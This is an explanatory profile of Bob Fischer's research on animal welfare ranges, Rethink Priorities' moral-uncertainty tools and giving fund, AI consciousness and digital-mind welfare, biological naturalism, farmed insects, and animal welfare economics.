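Fischer called it "a good objection" that the review found few missing traits even though many animals surely lack some of them. He would accept a discount of perhaps 25 to 50 per cent for this, but not 90 per cent. Halving the chicken estimate would raise the number of hens in the example from twelve to twenty-four, a small change compared with the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

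Bees have a higher median than salmon, which Fischer finds implausible. He let the result stand because the two intervals overlap heavily and he knew of no non-arbitrary way to correct it. One reader suggested that the ranking arose because the team had apparently started from its probability that crabs are sentient when it estimated the probability for salmon and carp. If so, the ranking comes from the sentience adjustment and is weak evidence of how bees and salmon differ in intensity of experience.

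Others wanted neuron counts to have more influence, which they expected to lower the scores of small animals. The team argued against relying on neuron counts alone and pointed out that some ways of using them would raise the scores of invertebrates. In surveys, people's judgments of animals' moral value correlate strongly with the number of neurons in the cortex, but Moss reports similarly strong correlations with total brain size and with how much people say they care about each animal. The surveys cover only a few very different animals, so almost any measure that puts humans at the top and small animals at the bottom will correlate with those judgments.

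Fischer's broadest reply to his critics is "Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results", the seventh post in the series. He argued that such results are unsurprising given the project's assumptions, and that they give no reason to think the assumptions mistaken. He was answering people who find it absurd that a chicken could have a third of a human's welfare range and conclude that the method must have gone wrong. He suggested that their intuitions may be about something else, such as how much they care about chickens. He made the same point to Nuño Sempere, who had combined the estimates with his own prior opinion and called this a Bayesian adjustment. Fischer thinks prior opinions about animals' welfare ranges are poorly calibrated and biased, and that people should mostly set them aside.

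If, as this defence holds, hedonism already makes similar ranges likely, the review of traits provides less independent support for them than the detailed table suggests. Much then depends on who has the burden of proof. The team's policy was to avoid positing differences between species that it could not justify. For instance, it had no evidence that a concept of self matters ten times more than parental care, so it did not assume this, although such a difference could change the results a great deal. A critic who expects large differences between a human brain and a chicken's will want evidence of similarity, and little of the available evidence bears directly on intensity.

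Fischer has described the models as toy models that make sense only alongside the more general arguments for small differences, and he regrets that the team didn't stress this more. He doesn't ask anyone to trust the precise figures, which the original post describes as placeholders, though the best available.

### *Weighing Animal Welfare*

Over the next year and a half, the team turned the project into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, which Oxford University Press published in 2024 and made free to read. Fischer (2024) explains that he is its editor because he led the project, and that the contributors are not all joint authors because some deserve credit for particular parts.

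The book keeps the basic method of the forum posts and defends it at greater length. One chapter responds to Tatjana Višak's arguments that all welfare ranges are the same. If she were right, a hen at her best would be as well off as a human at their best, and the project would have no differences to estimate. Another chapter examines how far to trust intuitions about animals, which gives the argument of "Don't Balk" a broader basis. The estimates appear in the eighth of nine chapters, "Some Tentative Welfare Range Estimates".

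In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer summarized the main result without giving a number. He wrote that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than those humans can have, and added, "I, for one, stand by that claim." The claim is easier to defend than the table because it could still be true if the medians changed a lot. But a funder choosing between hens and malaria nets can do little with it without an estimate of how much less intense the animals' pains are.

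### The Worldview Investigations Team

Fischer's CV lists research grants of $77,000 in 2021 and $650,000 in 2023. By 2023 he was also leading a team with a wider remit. In June of that year, Rethink Priorities listed its other members as the philosophers Clatterbuck and Derek Shiller, the quantitative researchers Arvo Muñoz Morán and David Bernard, and Laura Duffy, who had trained in statistics. A year later, *AMA* (Fischer, Clatterbuck et al. 2024) listed the members as Clatterbuck, Fischer, Muñoz Morán, Moss and Shiller.

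In its first large series, *Causes and Uncertainty: Rethinking Value in Expectation* (CURVE), the team asked whether funders should simply choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose one project is certain to do 50 units of good, while another helps shrimp and does 1,000 units if shrimp are sentient and none otherwise. If there is a 10 per cent chance that shrimp are sentient, the shrimp project has the higher expected value, at 100 units. But it also has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing, and a donor who strongly dislikes that risk might reasonably choose the first project. Clatterbuck examined the risks and rewards of such choices in a post on animals of uncertain sentience.

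Other posts listed on Fischer's Rethink Priorities profile varied the moral theory or the facts. "If Contractualism, Then AMF" (the Against Malaria Foundation) considered what contractualists should fund. "Charting the Precipice" examined the case for preventing human extinction, assuming that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period. This assumption matters because if the danger never falls, people saved from one catastrophe will probably face another before long, so saving them secures less of the future.

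The second series, *Charitable Resource Allocation Frameworks and Tools* (CRAFT), gave donors software for working through these uncertainties. Its Portfolio Builder helps them divide a budget between causes. The Moral Parliament Tool is for people who are unsure which moral view is correct. Users give each view a number of delegates according to how likely they think it is to be true, then choose how the delegates settle on a budget.

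That choice can matter as much as the moral views. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that only humans count and 40 per cent confident that chickens count too. Under a proportional rule, 60 per cent of the money would go to malaria nets and 40 per cent to helping chickens. Under majority rule, all of it would go to nets. If the delegates bargain, they might agree on a third project that neither side ranks first, such as making farms safer for both workers and birds. Each procedure has defenders, so a person can know how confident they are in each moral view and still not know how to spend the money.

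The team later made the tool customisable. Rethink Priorities' *Hayley Clatterbuck* profile lists versions for dividing money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects, for choosing among global health charities, and for disagreements in bioethics.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund to distribute donations itself, using a model that draws on the Moral Weight Project and both later series (Rethink Priorities, 2026). The model scores charitable funds under several worldviews and lowers a fund's score as it receives more money. It uses up to nine procedures to divide an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. The final split is an average of the results, weighted by the organisation's confidence in each procedure. Rethink Priorities distributed more than $700,000 in the first round.

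Nick Laing, a reader of the announcement, objected that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. He wrote that none of its members seemed to have a special interest in global health, and that two had been deeply involved in the Moral Weight Project. He thought their backgrounds could affect where the money went because the model involved so many subjective decisions. Davis answered that the people Laing had listed were not the main contributors, and that Carmen van Schoubroeck, who began in global health research, had led the project. Davis added that critics should point to particular inputs they thought wrong.

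Fischer had conceded part of Laing's point three years earlier, when he told a reader of the welfare range estimates that he was not above motivated reasoning after 12 years of work on animals. Publishing the inputs lets outsiders check for such bias, at least where they know which input to question. Donors who think the chicken weight is too high can enter a lower one in Donor Compass, the fund's online tool, and see how the recommended split changes.

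## Current roles: AI consciousness, insects and welfare economics

As of late 2026, Fischer still combines his professorship with research at Rethink Priorities. A 2026 call for abstracts on The Brains Blog lists both affiliations. His Effective Altruism Forum profile, which has posts up to May 2026, describes him as a senior researcher.

He also holds several smaller posts, most of them to do with insects. Texas State University lists these as ongoing, on a profile that has no date but includes an appointment from 2025:

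| Role | Since |
|---|---|
| Editor, *American Entomologist* | January 2023 |
| Officer, Insect Welfare Research Society | May 2023 |
| President, Animal Welfare Economics Working Group | January 2024 |
| Editorial review board member, *Journal of Insects as Food and Feed* | 2025 |

Fischer has sat on an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee, which oversees research on animals, since 2019. He also has a post at the Arthropoda Foundation, which funds research on insect welfare. He appealed for donations to such research with Daniela Waldhorn and Abraham Rowe in June 2024, and again that November.

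### Comparing animals with digital minds

The Moral Weight Project compared hens with people. In a 2024 article in *Utilitas*, Fischer and Jeff Sebo of New York University asked whether anyone could make a similar comparison between an animal and a computer system. They call welfare comparisons between biological beings and possible digital ones "intersubstrate". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips.

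In one of Fischer and Sebo's examples, Jeff has a paper cut, while Fob, a virtual human who otherwise resembles him, has a virtual severed artery. If there is a real chance that Fob is suffering, anyone who can help only one of them needs some idea of how much each has at stake. Fischer and Sebo think such choices could become common, because digital beings might one day outnumber biological ones as invertebrates now outnumber vertebrates. In 2024, they thought that no digital system was likely to have welfare yet. But academic research is slow, and they would rather have tools for comparing welfare before anyone needs them.

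As in the Moral Weight Project, such a comparison requires estimating each being's welfare range and where the being stands within it. In one of Fischer and Sebo's examples, an ant's range is a hundredth of an elephant's, so an elephant that is 10 per cent as badly off as it can be is worse off than an ant that is 50 per cent as badly off as it can be. Researchers cannot observe welfare ranges directly, so they rely on proxies, such as the traits that the project reviewed.

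For animals, the proxies depend on the assumption that welfare has broadly similar structures, functions and origins across species. Hens and humans have a common ancestor and similar nerve cells, but a silicon system has neither that ancestry nor those cells, so a trait that indicates intense pain in animals might indicate mild pain in a computer, or none. Fischer and Sebo accept that animal and silicon experiences might be too different to compare, even in principle.

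They still think the problem may be solvable, partly because researchers have overcome similar doubts before. Some experts once thought that nobody could compare welfare between two people, and others thought the same about two species, but researchers found enough similarities to make rough comparisons in both cases. This is fairly weak evidence about computers, because those similarities were biological and silicon systems have no biology.

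Their point about precision is stronger. A firefighter who can save either an elephant or an ant needs to know only that the elephant probably has more to lose. And to judge a policy that helps some beings and harms nobody, we need to know only whether each effect is good or bad, not how intense it is.

Fischer and Sebo also suggest that future AI systems, unlike ants, might be able to describe their experiences. They think it is reasonable to doubt such reports at present, and their case depends on progress in making AI systems trustworthy. They add that the problem is hardest if welfare consists of experiences, and that some of the evidence may be easier to observe if it consists of satisfied desires.

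Fischer and Sebo argue that the research is worth doing even if it will probably fail, because so many lives could depend on the answer. They also want researchers to work out fair ways of making decisions in case the comparisons prove impossible.

Even with a good method of comparing intensities, people would still have to decide how to treat a being that may feel nothing. Fischer and Clatterbuck addressed that problem in a 2023 forum post on animals of uncertain sentience and in "Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience", published in *Ethics* in 2025. One difficulty is that caution can favour different choices, depending on which mistake a donor most wants to avoid. Suppose a charity can prevent pain in either 1,000 chickens or a million insects that have a one in ten chance of being sentient. A donor who most wants to avoid wasting money will choose the chickens, while one who most wants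 to avoid the worst outcome, a million sentient insects left in pain, may choose the insects.

### The AI Cognition Initiative

In July 2024 Fischer, Shiller, Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán announced a project at Rethink Priorities on digital consciousness. That November, *The Welfare of Digital Minds* (Rethink Priorities, 2024) set out a wider research agenda. The Worldview Investigations Team wanted to start with the AI systems that people will actually build and how those systems work, then consider the philosophical questions in that light.

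The team gave two examples of what might go wrong. Users might torment AI companions that have the minds of full persons, or simple algorithms, such as those that predict film ratings, might have faint feelings and run in enormous numbers. Someone worried about the companions would study when to believe what an AI system says about itself, while someone worried about the algorithms would ask how simple a conscious system can be. The team compared this choice with the one funders face between humans and invertebrates, since invertebrates are likewise less likely to have welfare but far more numerous.

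This work is now part of the AI Cognition Initiative, a Rethink Priorities group that studies the minds, possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems. Its researchers also study how much risk an AI agent should take when it acts for a user. They say their work on consciousness builds on the Moral Weight Project.

Fischer helped announce the digital consciousness project, but he is not an author of any work in the AI Cognition Initiative's *Research Publications*. One of the listed studies is relevant to his article with Sebo. Luhan Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck gave eight language models choices that involved trade-offs, such as accepting restrictions on their capabilities. They found meaningfully coherent preferences in only 10.4 per cent of 48 combinations, and no detectable trade-off behaviour in 54.2 per cent. If AI preferences are this unstable, a theory that bases welfare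 on desires may not make comparisons much easier after all.

The group's largest published study, *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), is also by Fischer's colleagues. It combines 13 perspectives on consciousness, ranging from scientific theories to the informal view that a system is conscious if it seems like a person. The researchers asked experts how likely leading language models of 2024 were to have each of 206 indicators, such as an internal representation of themselves. They then started from a prior probability of 1/6 that a system is conscious and calculated how far the evidence should move that figure under each perspective.

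The median results ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. The lowest came from perspectives that stress resemblance to living things or the role of electromagnetic fields, and the highest from one that stresses cognitive complexity. The average across perspectives was 0.08 for the language models, about 0.5 for chickens and 0.85 for humans.

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that the language models had an 8 per cent chance of being conscious, because the figure depends heavily on a prior that they chose for illustration. They estimate that the evidence was about 0.43 times as likely if the models were conscious as if they were not. Their prior of 1/6 means odds of 1 to 5, or 0.2. Multiplying by 0.43 gives odds of 0.086, which is a probability of about 8 per cent. With the same evidence, a prior of 50 per cent would give a probability of about 30 per cent.

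The authors are more confident in the ranking of the systems and in the direction of the change, which was downward for the language models. But they excluded later reasoning models, so their result is a poor guide to systems in late 2026. *The Economist* used their model with updated data in August 2026.

### Does consciousness require biology?

The low scores from the biological perspective reflect a basic disagreement about what consciousness requires. Computational functionalists hold that running the right computations is enough, whatever the hardware. Biological naturalism covers views on which consciousness requires some biological properties. If it is true, an AI system on ordinary chips may lack something essential to consciousness, however intelligent it becomes.

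In May 2026 Fischer posted a long report on biological naturalism that Christian de Weerd had written for Rethink Priorities, mainly to inform the team's own thinking. De Weerd notes that the view has no settled definition. Some supporters say that only living things can be conscious, while others say only that the laws of nature make some biological property, such as metabolism or a kind of electrical signalling, necessary for consciousness. On the weaker version, an artificial system might have the required property without being alive.

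De Weerd describes a debate that is close to a stalemate. The best-known case against biological naturalism is David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness needs neurons, it must fade or vanish at some point during the operation while the person goes on saying that they are conscious and that nothing is different. Chalmers finds that unacceptable and concludes that neurons aren't essential to consciousness.

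Many biological naturalists reject the first step. They say no chip could do everything a neuron does, so the operation would change how the brain works. The argument therefore tends to persuade people who already doubted that biology matters.

Experiments haven't settled the matter either. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to many specialised processes. Evidence for the theory comes from living brains, which have both the broadcasting and the biology, so it can't show whether broadcasting alone would make a machine conscious. The philosopher Tom McClelland concludes that, without a deeper explanation of why any physical process produces consciousness, people should remain agnostic about conscious AI.

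Jonathan Birch of the London School of Economics is more hopeful and proposes a test that uses animals. Nicholas Humphrey has suggested that consciousness requires warm blood. If so, the behavioural signs of consciousness should appear together with warm blood across the animal kingdom. One proposed sign is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a gap in time. If cold-blooded animals also show such signs, that would be evidence against Humphrey's hypothesis.

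De Weerd finds several weaknesses in this test. Humphrey may not accept trace conditioning as a sign of consciousness, since he prefers signs such as play that involves the senses. Passing the test might not rule out conscious computers either, because Humphrey thinks warm blood matters for making nerve signals faster and more stable, and a computer can be fast and stable without it. The test also can't be applied to metabolism, one of the most popular candidates, because every animal has a metabolism and there are none without one to compare. Supporters of the metabolism view must therefore explain what metabolism contributes to experience, which is harder than finding a correlation.

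Fischer, Clatterbuck and Josh Armstrong of UCLA organised a conference on these questions in Los Angeles on November 5–6, 2026. In their *CFA* on PhilEvents, they called biological naturalism underdeveloped and asked mainly for papers developing it, though they welcomed criticism meant to help it overcome obstacles. They announced Birch, Ned Block, Rosa Cao, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Matthias Michel as keynote speakers. Cao has argued that chips could not replace neurons in the way Chalmers imagines.

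The conference went ahead as planned. The UCLA Department of Philosophy updated its posted schedule on the opening day, and the PhilEvents page *Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* still listed the event for that day and the next. Taking part doesn't mean that Fischer accepts biological naturalism, and his article with Sebo leaves open whether silicon systems could have welfare.

### Farmed insects

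Fischer has done much more work on insects than on AI. He thinks there is growing evidence that at least some insects behave in ways attributable to pleasure and pain, according to the San Marcos Record's *Bob Fischer discusses ethics of insect sentience with Big Ideas TXST podcast*.

He argued for taking farmed insects seriously in two forum posts in November 2025. The title of one, "To a first approximation, all farmed animals are bugs", is a claim about how many farmed animals are insects. In the other, "Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird", he argued that people who worry about insects aren't eccentric. The posts drew 41 and 30 comments.

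The Moral Weight Project's median welfare range is 0.332 for chickens and 0.013 for black soldier flies, which farmers raise for animal feed. By those figures, about 26 flies have as much welfare at stake at a given moment as one chicken. If there are more than about 26 farmed flies for every farmed chicken at any one time, and their lives are equally bad, the flies' welfare matters more in total.

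A critic can object that the multiplication gives large numbers too much influence, because if the flies feel nothing, the total is zero however many there are. This objection is about where to spend limited money. It is a much weaker reason to reject cheap precautions on farms that will raise insects anyway.

It is also hard to know what an insect would want. A person can guess that a hen dislikes a crowded cage, but larvae of some species crowd together by choice. Fischer has worked on this problem with the entomologist Meghan Barrett, and one of their 2023 articles is subtitled "Beyond the Question of Sentience". That year they also published a review of welfare on black soldier fly farms with two other researchers.

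Slaughter is easier to address, because a quick death is better than a slow one whatever else larvae want. In 2024 Barrett, Fischer and others published recommendations for grinding black soldier fly larvae so that they die instantly. A farmer who follows this advice loses only the cost of doing so if the larvae feel nothing, and benefits every larva the farm kills if they feel pain.

Fischer's list of publications at Texas State University also includes work for scientists who use insects. He and Barrett surveyed entomologists' knowledge of insect welfare and their attitudes to it, and in 2025 he contributed to a study of how researchers report the ethical treatment of insects. Another 2025 article is about whether scientists should use fruit flies instead of mice in pain research. Ethical guidance often favours replacing mice with simpler animals, but whether this reduces suffering depends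 on how many animals are used. If an experiment needs 1,000 flies in place of ten mice, suffering falls only if each fly suffers less than a hundredth as much as a mouse.

In *American Entomologist*, Fischer and various co-authors have written about broader problems in the profession, including fake images of insects that could mislead taxonomists, the duties of entomologists who testify in court, and public campaigns against the spotted lanternfly. Because these articles address entomologists' own work, they can reach people who don't already care about insect welfare, whom a society devoted to the subject could easily miss.

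### Animals in economic policy

In March 2026 Fischer posted a database of near-term interventions for wild animals. Such measures are hard to compare because helping one species can affect others. A vaccine that lets more foxes survive, for instance, may be bad for rabbits, so an estimate of its value that leaves out the rabbits could be wrong about whether it does good overall.

Governments face similar problems when they use benefit-cost analysis, which means putting a money value on a policy's good and bad effects and comparing the totals. Economists usually include animal welfare only through what people will pay for it. If shoppers will pay an extra dollar for eggs from uncaged hens, that dollar is the benefit, and the hens' own gain doesn't count separately.

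In "Monetizing Animal Welfare Impacts for Benefit–Cost Analysis" (2024), Fischer, Mark Budolfson, Romain Espinosa and Nicolas Treich proposed counting animals' welfare gains directly. An analyst estimates how much a policy changes each animal's quality of life, adjusts this for how much welfare the species can have relative to humans, and multiplies by the number of animals. The result is in the same units used for human health, so the analyst can apply the monetary value that a government already places on a year of healthy life.

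In the Moral Weight Project's cage-free example, the reform was worth 0.083 healthy human years per hen per year at the median estimate for chickens. If a government values a healthy year at $100,000, the benefit is about $8,300 per hen per year. At the 5th percentile it is $50, and at the 95th about $21,700. If the reform cost $10 per hen per year, the benefit would exceed the cost at all three values, so officials wouldn't need to know which was right.

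The same figures can make the method look absurd. At the median, freeing 100 million hens from cages would be worth $830 billion a year, far more than anyone would pay for it. A critic may conclude that the welfare estimates are wrong, or that a government shouldn't spend its citizens' money on benefits they don't want. A defender can reply that willingness to pay measures what hens are worth to people, and that a harm to hens is no smaller because people won't pay to prevent it. That reply supports showing officials the figure, but it doesn't settle how much weight a democratic government should give it when voters disagree.

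The method also needs better data than many welfare assessments provide. Fischer discussed this in a 2025 article, "Beyond ordinal scales". An ordinal scale ranks things without showing how far apart they are. If an inspector only ranks an aviary above a cage, an official can't tell whether the difference is worth $1 or $1,000.

As president of the Animal Welfare Economics Working Group, Fischer has tried to interest more economists in such questions, and he publicised a 2025 conference on them at the Paris School of Economics. PhilPeople lists a 2026 article he wrote with Avram Hiller on justice for animals in the models economists use to estimate the costs of climate change. Adding animals to those models could raise or lower the estimated costs, since a warmer climate would help some species and harm others. Economists would also have to decide whether having more wild animals is a benefit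 if most of them die young.
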